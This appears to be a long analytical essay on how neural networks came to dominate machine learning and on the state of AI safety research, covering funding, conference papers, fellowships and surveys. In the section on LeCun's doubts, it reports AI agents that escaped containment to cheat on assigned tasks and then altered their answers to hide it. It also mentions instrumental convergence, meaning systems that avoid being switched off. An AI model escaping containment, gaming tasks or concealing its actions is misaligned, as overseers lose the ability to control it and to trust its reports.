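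Hooker somewhat exaggerates how complete the method already was. AlexNet also used dropout and rectified units, neither of which was standard in the 1980s. Hardt and Recht (2021) go further in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, saying that research in the decade after Rosenblatt's perceptron had "essentially all the ingredients" of modern machine learning from labelled examples. But researchers then had no dependable way to train hidden units, so faster chips alone would have done little for them.

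In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) sees a pattern in what Hooker treats as an accident. He argues that computing power keeps getting cheaper, so general methods that can use more of it eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. In chess, and later in Go, programs that searched huge numbers of moves overtook programs built on expert knowledge. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. (Sutton places this contest in the 1970s, but his description fits the DARPA contests of 1987 and 1988.) In vision, deep learning replaced hand-designed features. The lesson is bitter because researchers find it satisfying to build in their knowledge, and doing so helps at first.

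The two essays disagree about what researchers can influence. Sutton treats cheaper computing as a given, so a researcher's main choice is whether to work on a method that can exploit it. Hooker thinks the kind of computing matters as much as the amount, and that a different method could have succeeded on a different chip. She wants governments and companies to pay for riskier hardware, and better software for trying an idea on several kinds of chip. A new chip typically takes two to three years to develop and costs $30 million to $80 million, far more than most research groups can afford.

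*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more optimistic. It recommends that researchers help create a market for new chips by writing algorithms for them before they are widely available. This is easier for a group whose approach is already dominant. Hooker describes how newer chips concentrate on the multiplications that today's neural networks need. This put even Hinton's group, which had benefited from earlier hardware, at a disadvantage when it tried an alternative design. Its capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips.

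The largest speed-up that Raina and colleagues measured with a gaming card was 72 times, or about six doublings. If ordinary processors had doubled in speed every two years, they would have needed roughly 12 years to catch up with the 2009 card, but the speed of a single core had already stopped rising much. A rich company could still use more processors, as Google did in 2012 when it trained a network on 16,000 of them. Without gaming cards, deep learning might therefore have arrived several years later, and more probably at a large company than in a university laboratory.

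Sutton's argument explains the general shift toward learning from data better than it explains why neural networks won. His essay would not have helped a researcher in 1995 choose between SVMs and neural networks, because both learn from data. It also would not have helped much in predicting when neural networks would succeed. A researcher who bet on them that year would have been right, but might have waited most of a career for proof.

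### Other people had the same chips

Neural network researchers relied on gaming cards and photographs that other people had made, and any vision group could have used them too. Eleven teams entered the first ImageNet contest in 2010, but nobody submitted a deep neural network until 2012. In Fligstein and McAdam's terms, the hardware and data were an outside shock that made little difference until someone treated it as an opportunity.

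Neural network researchers were partly responsible for their own luck. They were looking for such an opportunity, and Hooker cites attempts to run neural networks on graphics cards from as early as 2004, two years before CUDA. They also wrote some of the software they needed. Hooker counts software as part of the lottery, and describes how the favourite languages of symbolic AI made neural networks awkward to program. Lush, one of the tools that made this easier, came from LeCun and Léon Bottou in 2002.

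Researchers outside Hinton's circle also kept the methods alive. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that the two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, published much of the work that deep learning was built on. Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had trained large networks on graphics cards by 2010. If Hinton's circle had given up in 2005, other researchers could still have learned the methods from published papers.

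Without the Toronto team, a result like AlexNet's could plausibly have taken a few more years, but not decades, because there was so much money to be made from improving speech recognition or image search. Zeiler and Fergus matched AlexNet's result in about a year, but they had the Toronto team's software as a model and LeCun as a colleague. Researchers starting from old papers would have had to rediscover many practical details, such as how to choose the starting weights and how to stop a large network from memorising its training examples.

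### Programmes that had support and did not prevail

One way to judge how much patient funding and stubborn leaders mattered is to look at programmes that had the same advantages and lost.

Expert systems had far more support than CIFAR ever gave neural networks. These programs drew conclusions from facts and if-then rules supplied by specialists. Feigenbaum, their best-known champion, belonged to the small group that DARPA favoured, and he recalled meetings where 20 or 30 leading researchers helped the agency plan its next projects. Expert systems worked well on narrow tasks, such as deciding which loans a bank customer could have, and investors rushed to fund more ambitious systems.

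But people had to enter every piece of an expert system's knowledge by hand, and the systems failed badly when something was missing. One medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered the fact that men cannot have such diseases. The market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s. Their supporters had all four advantages that Frickel and Gross list: prestigious backers, money, places to meet, and a message that appealed to their audience. These made the approach dominant for a time but could not make it work on harder problems.

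Japan's Fifth Generation project was a ten-year national effort to build supercomputers for AI. It alarmed the American government enough that DARPA put $1 billion into its own computing programme. Hooker notes that the Japanese machines favoured logic programming, but logic programming did not become the basis of modern AI. The project's backers had chosen both a goal and a type of hardware in advance, so they were poorly placed to benefit when learning from data turned out to work better. CIFAR's programme cost much less and left its members free to change their methods.

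Bayesian nonparametrics is a closer comparison, because it competed at the same conferences in the same decade. Its statistical models can become more complex as data accumulate. For example, a model that sorts documents into topics can add a new topic when the existing ones no longer fit. In the 2000s these models rivalled SVMs by combining good results with attractive theory, and no one suggests that reviewers turned them away. But their respectability was not much help once deep learning had become far more accurate, and they were among the approaches that lost ground after 2013.

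SVMs also don't fit the usual story, because they show that a method can succeed without a long period of exclusion. They spread quickly through machine learning in the mid-1990s on their merits. Only a few years earlier, in 1990, Vladimir Vapnik, the Soviet mathematician who developed much of the theory behind them, had moved to Bell Labs, where LeCun was working on neural networks. Supporters of SVMs did not have to endure decades of neglect first.

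Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and people remember these four because each was prominent for a time. The more important missing cases are small programmes that loyal researchers kept going for decades without result. If ten other groups were as patient as the neural network researchers, five of them might have succeeded, or none, and the history of neural networks would be the same. A funder therefore can't use that history to estimate how often patience leads to success.

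Deep learning's history shows that a method can look like a dead end for many years and still turn out to work, which is a reason not to treat a field's current opinion as final. It also offers an unusually clean comparison between methods. Between 2010 and 2012, SVMs and neural networks competed in the same kind of contest on the same sort of photographs, and the neural network won because it could make better use of data and computing power. Neither CIFAR's money nor Hinton's persistence could have given that advantage to a method that lacked it.

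## What changed once neural network researchers led the field?

Within two years of AlexNet's victory, Google and Facebook had each hired one of the three best-known leaders of the neural network revival. Companies soon owned most of the field's largest models and the computers needed to train them. The new leaders continued to judge methods by their scores on shared tests, the standard by which they had won. Other researchers asked for better explanations, or for an account of the harm a method might do. They got attention and a few new rules, but better scores remained the main route to success.

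### Into the companies

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever founded the company DNNresearch in 2012. Google bought it in March 2013 for its research on neural networks, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) reported that Google did not disclose the price, but Fortune (2023) later put it at $44 million. Google had already provided $600,000 for the group's work. The student newspaper The Varsity (2013) described this as an investment in the start-up, but the university called it a gift to Hinton's research group.

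Hinton kept a part-time post at the university and told The Varsity that he and his students could work on and publish whatever they liked. Google could also run larger models than any university could. Peter Norvig, one of its research directors, recalled in MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's.

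LeCun announced on 9 December 2013 that he would direct a new AI laboratory at Facebook and stay on part-time as a professor at New York University. *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013) quotes his post, which ended "And we are hiring!" One recruit was his colleague Rob Fergus, whose reconstruction of AlexNet had helped answer the doubters.

In January 2014 Google reportedly paid more than $400 million for DeepMind, a London company with about 50 staff and no product. Yoshua Bengio told MIT Technology Review that there were only about 50 deep learning experts in the world and that DeepMind employed about a dozen of them. Bengio stayed in Montreal, saying that ten times the pay would not make him happier and that a professor could pursue very long-term goals. But companies had begun to give him grants, and he planned to go from four graduate students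 to 15.

Pay kept rising. Onstad reported in 2018 that even recent graduates could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in Silicon Valley. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reported that OpenAI was paying retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million by the start of 2026. Sutskever, who had described Hinton's students as outsiders, told Onstad that "now we've become the establishment".

In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave Bengio, Hinton and LeCun the 2018 Turing Award. The citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019) credits them with making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". ACM's announcement, reproduced in DFKI's *Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution Receive ACM A.M. Turing Award* (2019), calls their methodology the field's dominant paradigm and notes that Google funded the $1 million prize. In the University of Toronto's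 *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*, Hinton took the award as a sign that computer scientists now accepted that "this stuff isn't crazy".

In October 2024 Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics, sharing 11 million Swedish kronor equally. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) gives most attention to the Boltzmann machine, which Hinton built with tools from statistical physics. AlexNet didn't use Boltzmann machines, so the prize honoured different work from that which persuaded computer vision researchers to adopt neural networks. The prize came years after neural networks had become dominant, so it can't have contributed to their rise.

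The laboratories continued after their founders left. Wright (2026) mentions in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* that Hinton left Google in 2023 and warned of AI's dangers, and that LeCun has since left Meta, Facebook's parent, to start his own company.

### How much of the field belongs to companies

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the shift in a 2023 article in the journal Science, which Eastwood, in *Study*, summarises for MIT's business school. Their main figures are:

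| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs in North America who took jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of the time that industry, alone or with universities, had the best result on 20 benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

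The benchmark figures flatter industry somewhat, because they count a joint project with a university as industry's. The change in large models is much greater than the change in conference papers, and later data follow the same pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that industry now produces over 90 percent of notable models. For 2024, the research group Epoch AI found no notable model from academia at all, according to Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*

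Companies build most foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks, but universities still publish more papers about them. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) credits 4,851 papers to 611 academic institutions and 1,425 to 163 industrial ones, an average of about eight per academic institution and nine per industrial one. Google and Microsoft published more than any other institution.

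The movement of AI researchers from academia to industry may be reversing. According to a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22 percent from 2022 to 2024, and the additional graduates went into academia. Most graduates may still choose industry, since the finding about academia covers only the increase.

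Money explains much of the gap. In 2021 American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI research, about what Google had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Thompson told Eastwood that work in the pharmaceutical industry is split more evenly, because universities can identify a promising drug target cheaply and leave the expensive trials to companies. AI research is harder to divide this way, because improving a large model usually requires the whole model, which a company owns.

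Companies have also contributed a good deal to academic research, including Google's TensorFlow and Meta's PyTorch, the software that most academics use to build neural networks. But companies now disclose less about their best systems. AlexNet's developers published its training code, dataset size and parameter count. Stanford HAI reports that developers increasingly withhold these details, and that the most capable models are the least transparent.

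### The alchemy dispute

At NIPS in December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award for a paper that had proved its worth over ten years. It concerned kernel methods such as support vector machines, which are slow on large datasets because they apply a function *k*(*x*, *y*) to every pair of training examples. Rahimi and Recht had found a cheap approximation:

*k*(*x*, *y*) ≈ *z*(*x*) · *z*(*y*)

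Here *z* uses randomly chosen functions to turn each example into a list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. 100,000 examples form about 5 billion pairs to compare, but their lists, at 1,000 numbers each, contain only 100 million numbers in total.

Rahimi, who by then worked at Google, used the acceptance speech to criticise the field. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said. He granted that alchemists had contributed to metallurgy, medicine and glassmaking, but they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought methods that nobody understood might be good enough for sharing photographs, but he objected to relying on them in health care and public debate. He asked for simple experiments and theorems that would explain why the popular techniques worked.

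One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training and often makes training much faster. Its inventors said it worked by stabilising the inputs that each layer receives. He complained that people repeated this explanation without evidence.

LeCun replied on Facebook that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers often build something useful before anyone can explain it, as when the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He said researchers who disliked the lack of theory should help develop it. He also called Rahimi's attitude dangerous, because a similar one had led machine learning researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years despite good evidence that they worked.

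LeCun's history is only partly right, because the rival methods of the 1990s had practical advantages too. Rahimi also had not asked anyone to give up neural networks. LeCun's stronger point was that a field that insists on understanding a method before using it may abandon one that works, and neural networks are a good example of such a method.

Later work on batch normalisation supported both men. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues at MIT destabilised the layers' inputs by adding random noise after each normalisation step. The network still trained about as well as before, so the popular explanation was inadequate, as Rahimi had suspected. The technique was still useful, as LeCun would have expected. Rahimi had asked for fairly simple experiments like this one.

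The complaint persists. *Position*, published by ICML in 2026, argues that reviewers treat size and complexity as signs of depth, and that this favours laboratories with large budgets. Its author, Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez, wants researchers to start with an idea about how networks learn, work out what pattern it predicts in a real network, and design an experiment to look for that pattern.

One of his examples comes from the theory behind support vector machines. Mathematicians proved that, in some simple cases, the standard training procedure for neural networks gradually finds the same widest-margin boundary as a support vector machine, even though it isn't explicitly designed to. If something similar happens in deep networks, the margin should keep growing after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training examples. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li found this pattern in 2020 in networks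 trained on MNIST and CIFAR images. The theory of support vector machines thus helped to explain the deep networks that had replaced them, and modest datasets were enough to show it.

### What researchers value in their papers

Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied which qualities machine learning researchers value in their own work. They chose 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper line by line and recorded how the researchers justified their project and which features they presented as strengths.

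They identified 59 values. The most common were performance, generalisation (doing well on new data), quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15 percent of the papers linked their project to a need in society, and only 1 percent discussed possible harm. The share of papers with ties to companies, through authors or funding, nearly doubled between the two periods, to 79 percent.

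Researchers who left harm out of a paper were not necessarily indifferent to it, since conference papers are short and reviewers had not asked for such a discussion. Highly cited papers may also differ from ordinary ones, but students imitate them, so what they leave out matters. The sample's dates matter too, because half of its years come before AlexNet. Neural network researchers inherited the preference for performance and, having done well under it, had little reason to change it.

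### An attempt to add a standard

In 2020 NeurIPS, the field's most prestigious conference, required every author to include a statement of the work's broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and future consequences for society. The organisers added this standard of their own accord, which is close to what some safety researchers hope for.

The requirement was mild. Reviewers were to check whether the statement was adequate, but the organisers said they would not reject any paper solely because of it. Researchers submitting theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society.

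Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos (2021) analysed a sample of the statements. Authors wrote about privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, among other subjects, and some suggested ways to reduce the harm. But some statements were much more specific than others. It is much easier to write that a method might be misused than to say who might misuse it, how, and whether the paper makes misuse more likely.

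Carolyn Ashurst, Emmie Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the conference's papers and concluded that such a rule needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of its purpose. Incentives seem the most important of these. A researcher who spent a week thinking about possible harm gained almost nothing over one who wrote a paragraph on the night of the deadline, whereas a week spent improving the results could get the paper accepted.

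In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist. Alongside questions about limitations, proofs and reproducibility, it includes one on whether authors have discussed possible negative effects on society. They may answer no and explain why. ICML made an impact statement compulsory in 2024, but supplied a stock sentence for authors who thought nothing needed highlighting. Both conferences still had these rules in 2025.

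The episode shows that people inside machine learning can add a requirement quickly, and that most authors will comply. It is weaker evidence about whether such a rule changes research, because nobody can observe the projects that authors abandoned or altered after thinking about the consequences. Still, a standard that almost never affects acceptance is unlikely to influence research as much as one that often does. DARPA's speech contests, by contrast, changed research within a few years because the teams' funding depended on their scores.

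### What a challenger faces now

In 2012 a professor and two students won the field's most respected contest using two gaming graphics cards. Allen and Taufer report that in a 2024 survey, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. That is twice as many processors as the 2012 team used, and each is probably much faster. But the computing power used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, so academics are now much further behind the frontier than they were in 2012.

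Public funding only partly makes up for this. The National AI Research Resource, an American pilot scheme that shares computers and data, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. But the National Science Foundation funded only 19 percent of applications in the 2025 financial year, down from 26 percent. Allen and Taufer worry that money is going to fewer, larger projects in fashionable areas, which would leave less for unusual ideas, as neural networks were when Canada's research councils supported Hinton.

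Checking other people's results has also become harder. Sceptics came to accept AlexNet partly because other groups could rebuild it cheaply. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that groups without industrial computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about today's leading systems. They can still study smaller models or the behaviour of a finished product, but a company can reply that its newest model is different.

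The tests have changed as well. ImageNet's organisers had no system of their own to promote, and they hid the answers from every team. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created, and then used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI and Epoch AI had kept the funding secret until then, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, but outsiders had to take its word in a way that ImageNet's contestants never did.

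In a second case, Branford and Kraft quote LeCun as saying that the Llama 4 results from Meta, his former employer, were "fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. They also cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which had a disputed definition of what they measured or no definition at all. Researchers who challenge the established methods may not persuade anyone by winning on such a benchmark, or learn much by losing.

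New methods can still take over in a field led by neural network researchers. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) describe a second wave of change after deep learning's rise, in which the transformer, a type of neural network designed for translation, began to replace older types such as convolutional networks. But researchers at Google, one of the companies that already led the field, introduced the transformer in 2017. Fishman and Hancox-Li worry that relying on one design will make alternatives harder to develop, since researchers build their tools, chips and skills around it.

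Companies also influence which questions researchers ask. Ahmed told Eastwood that if industry sets the benchmarks, young researchers are more likely to follow its lead than to think differently. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says there is already evidence that industry influences the focus of safety research.

A university group can still test an idea on a small network, find a flaw in a released model or write a better benchmark without a data centre. But to show that a new training method works on the most powerful systems, it would usually need a company's computers. The company would decide whether to run the experiment and how much of the result to publish.

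## Where does AI safety stand by the same measures?

AI safety researchers have far more funding in 2026 than neural network researchers had before 2012, and two of the three most famous neural network researchers now support AI safety work. Safety researchers publish hundreds of papers a year at the leading machine learning conferences. But a few companies own the systems that safety researchers most want to study and change, and those companies employ many of the researchers.

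### Counting papers and people

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading conferences, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, leaving aside NeurIPS 2026. A language model that read every title and abstract classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. Most of the growth came after 2023:

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety papers per 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 3 |
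| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 10 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 15 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 42 |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 61 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 83 |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wide definition would give a larger share, because it would include research on fairness, truthfulness and reliability, which the language model put into other categories. A narrow definition would give a far smaller share, because 657 of the papers were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, and many people work on that for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Only 103 papers, less than 0.2 percent of everything the conferences accepted, dealt mainly with dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, the control of untrustworthy systems, or models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. This figure somewhat understates the field's work, since safety researchers publish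 much of it on forums and company websites.

In 2000, having "neural networks" in a paper's title was correlated with rejection at NIPS. AI safety papers probably don't face a similar penalty, since their share of papers doubled in two years.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 600 people worked full-time on technical safety and another 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The 744 safety papers of 2025 probably had well over 600 authors, so many of those authors must spend most of their time on something else. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available full text, only 150 had identifiable backing from a safety organisation or funder, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. Most of the growth in safety papers therefore comes from machine learning researchers outside the safety community, as one would expect if the subject were entering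 the mainstream.

Academic posts are harder to count, because universities rarely hire someone as a professor of AI safety. Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 will pay for about 70 more Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, according to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026). The scheme covers AI research in general, but some of its professors already work on alignment. In the conference count, MATS led the most safety papers, with 48, just ahead of Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, and Google DeepMind. MATS is a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Much of safety research depends on organisations that must keep raising money, unlike neural network research before 2012, which depended on professors with permanent jobs.

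### Support from the winners of the last contest

Frickel and Gross expect a movement to emerge when high-status members of a field complain about its direction. Hinton has warned of AI's dangers since leaving Google in 2023. In October 2026, he and Bengio joined 400 scientists in asking for an international AI regulator and for companies to make security breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

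Bengio explains his change of mind in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to researchers at the leading AI companies. He writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. The release of ChatGPT convinced him that AI was much further along than he had assumed. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that will not scheme against people. His design starts with a system that only makes honest predictions, and he believes this system can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the guarantees would hold in practice, and expect the companies' systems to be too far ahead by the time LawZero's is ready.

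Few movements have had converts as prominent as Hinton and Bengio. AI safety had already taken shape by the mid-2010s, before they joined, so their support can help it grow but doesn't explain how it emerged. Their Turing Award for work on neural networks also doesn't show that they are right about risk, since LeCun shared the award and disagrees with both of them about it.

LeCun has given several reasons for doubting that AI threatens humanity. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate is a product of evolution. Machines did not evolve, so they would want power only if people built that desire into them. LeCun also thinks the danger is remote because language models lack the grasp of the physical world, the memory and the planning that human-level intelligence requires. In 2024 he told The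 Wall Street Journal that talk of AI as a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." He expects engineers to make advanced AI safe as they build it, much as they did with jet engines. The design he proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) includes a module that the system's learning cannot alter, which scores how undesirable each situation is.

The argument from evolution is the weakest. A system with no urge to dominate can still resist control because control gets in the way of its task. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, describes AI agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, then altered their answers to hide it. These incidents also count against the idea that systems must reach human-level understanding before they can cause serious trouble. LeCun's point about engineering holds up better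 because companies add safeguards after failures, but it is reassuring only if the early failures are small enough to learn from.

### Hundreds of times CIFAR's budget

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and building up the field, and was on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Even after adjusting for inflation, the 2026 total would be several hundred times NCAP's budget of about C$1 million a year.

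Funding totals also depend on definitions. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $409 million by adding up the public grant lists of two funds, one of which is not limited to AI. The 13 funders in the bulletin's table gave a total of about $570 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Some of this money is counted twice because funders also give to each other.

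The comparison somewhat overstates how well funded safety research is, because safety funders often have to pay for salaries and computers, which NCAP mostly did not. Coefficient Giving's biggest safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

The money also comes from few people. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected 2026 total, and most of its money comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Manifund reports that Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the main 2026 round of another large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Another $250 million is expected to come from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large share of OpenAI. NCAP's members depended for funding on several public bodies that had no comparable interest in what the researchers concluded.

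Governments are beginning to provide an alternative to industry funding. Canada is investing C$150 million in LawZero and Germany €100 million, according to *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute leads a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, although the fund's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

All these sums are small compared with the companies' own spending. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company spends in 17 days what all 13 funders together expected to give in the whole year.

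Some of the companies' spending goes to safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only one week, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. But 6 percent of even a modest part of Anthropic's computing budget would exceed most of the philanthropic budgets on Manifund's list.

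### What CIFAR does for safety

Canada's government gave CIFAR C$27 million to run the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (infonews.ca) reports that the first ten received C$100,000 each. One of these is Bengio's study of the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. That leaves C$1.4 million for the other two, which appear to be larger networks on fabricated evidence in the courts and on linguistic inequality.

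Those subjects fit CIFAR's wide definition of safety, which covers discrimination, deepfakes, cyberattacks and unreliable information as well as the loss of human control. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme would start with known and emerging risks rather than threats to humanity's survival. In March 2026 CIFAR added eight projects in the social sciences and humanities, worth over C$1 million (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). Someone who uses "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe would therefore count only part of this money.

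*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four alignment projects that come closer to that narrower meaning. Each receives C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year, as part of the British-led fund. In one, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta will estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to detect. If a language model does something dangerous once in every million requests, the chance that 10,000 random test requests reveal no failure is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99 percent. A clean test result would therefore be almost no evidence that the model is safe, and a popular service might still produce the failure many times a day.

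Each of these grants is more than three times NCAP's annual budget per member. But NCAP supported one group that met regularly for years around a shared question, while the safety programme has mostly paid separate teams for a year at a time. CIFAR says it also wants to build a community and support longer collaborations. Short grants make this harder, because a team with one year of funding has little time to abandon a failing method and find a better one, as NCAP's members did with layer-by-layer training.

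### Fellowships instead of a summer school

Frickel and Gross's third condition is recruitment, through places that allow "sustained contact with potential recruits" (quoted in Muehlhauser). NCAP's first summer school was a week in Toronto for 28 people. Safety researchers have built a series of courses, fellowships and incubators, many of which last months.

*Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. Some of the programmes train people for policy work or journalism, so the total isn't a count of new machine learning researchers. About a fifth of the alumni had done more than one fellowship. This may mean that the programmes form a connected community, or that some people move from one fellowship to another because they can't find a permanent job.

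Some evidence supports the gloomier reading. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg mentions applying for short-term AI safety research jobs for several months, mostly without success. Yet Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Both can be true if the field has plenty of beginners but too few people who can lead a project. NCAP had the opposite balance, with several senior professors and few students, which probably made it easier to teach each newcomer well.

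Funding now makes it easier to enter AI safety. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, according to Manifund, and it offers up to $200,000 to people who want to switch to full-time work on safety or biosecurity. Companies also recruit through funded fellowships, and *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's among the most competitive. These fellows learn from the field's incumbents, unlike students at NCAP's school, whose professors wanted to change their field.

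### Arguments that machine learning researchers accept

A movement also needs to frame its ideas to fit the concerns of people already in the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of those concerns, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 70 percent thought safety research deserved higher priority. The survey defined safety research broadly, as work meant mainly to reduce AI's risks rather than improve its capabilities.

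The researchers worried most about familiar kinds of harm. Eighty-six percent saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easy to spread, and 79 percent about the manipulation of public opinion. They were more divided about extinction. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Just over half called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems.

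Unfamiliarity with the arguments may be part of the reason some experts are less concerned about AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Better explanations might persuade some of them, though people who already think a subject is silly have little reason to read about it.

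Both surveys took place before the incidents of 2026, so they may understate how worried researchers are now. They also suggest that safety researchers do better when they connect their work to a problem that others already recognise. Jiang's project does this well, because statisticians have long studied rare failures and can find the question interesting without having a view on superintelligence. However, people may take up the familiar problem and ignore the larger danger that motivated it.

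### Challengers on the payroll

Safety researchers don't fit neatly into Fligstein and McAdam's division between incumbents and challengers. Many work for the incumbents and can use their best models. In the conference count, Google DeepMind's staff contributed to 107 safety papers, OpenAI's to 74 and Anthropic's to 51. The heads of these companies have adopted some of the challengers' language. Bengio says that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the UN Security Council speeches very similar to his own.

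Whether safety researchers can change a company's plans matters more than whether its chief executive agrees with them in a speech. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone, that its central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus has to reassure investors, so it may understate how much a company would sacrifice, but it also commits the company to very little. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that industry insiders think the race between companies and countries may be incompatible with safety.

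Safety researchers inside AI companies influence many details but do not set the pace of development. Fligstein and McAdam describe a similar settlement, in which incumbents bring some challengers into their coalition and remain in charge.

Joining a company was an easier choice for neural network researchers in 2013 than it is for safety researchers now. Google and Facebook offered neural network researchers larger computers and better pay to build more accurate networks, which they already wanted to do. Safety researchers, however, may conclude that their employer should delay its most important product.

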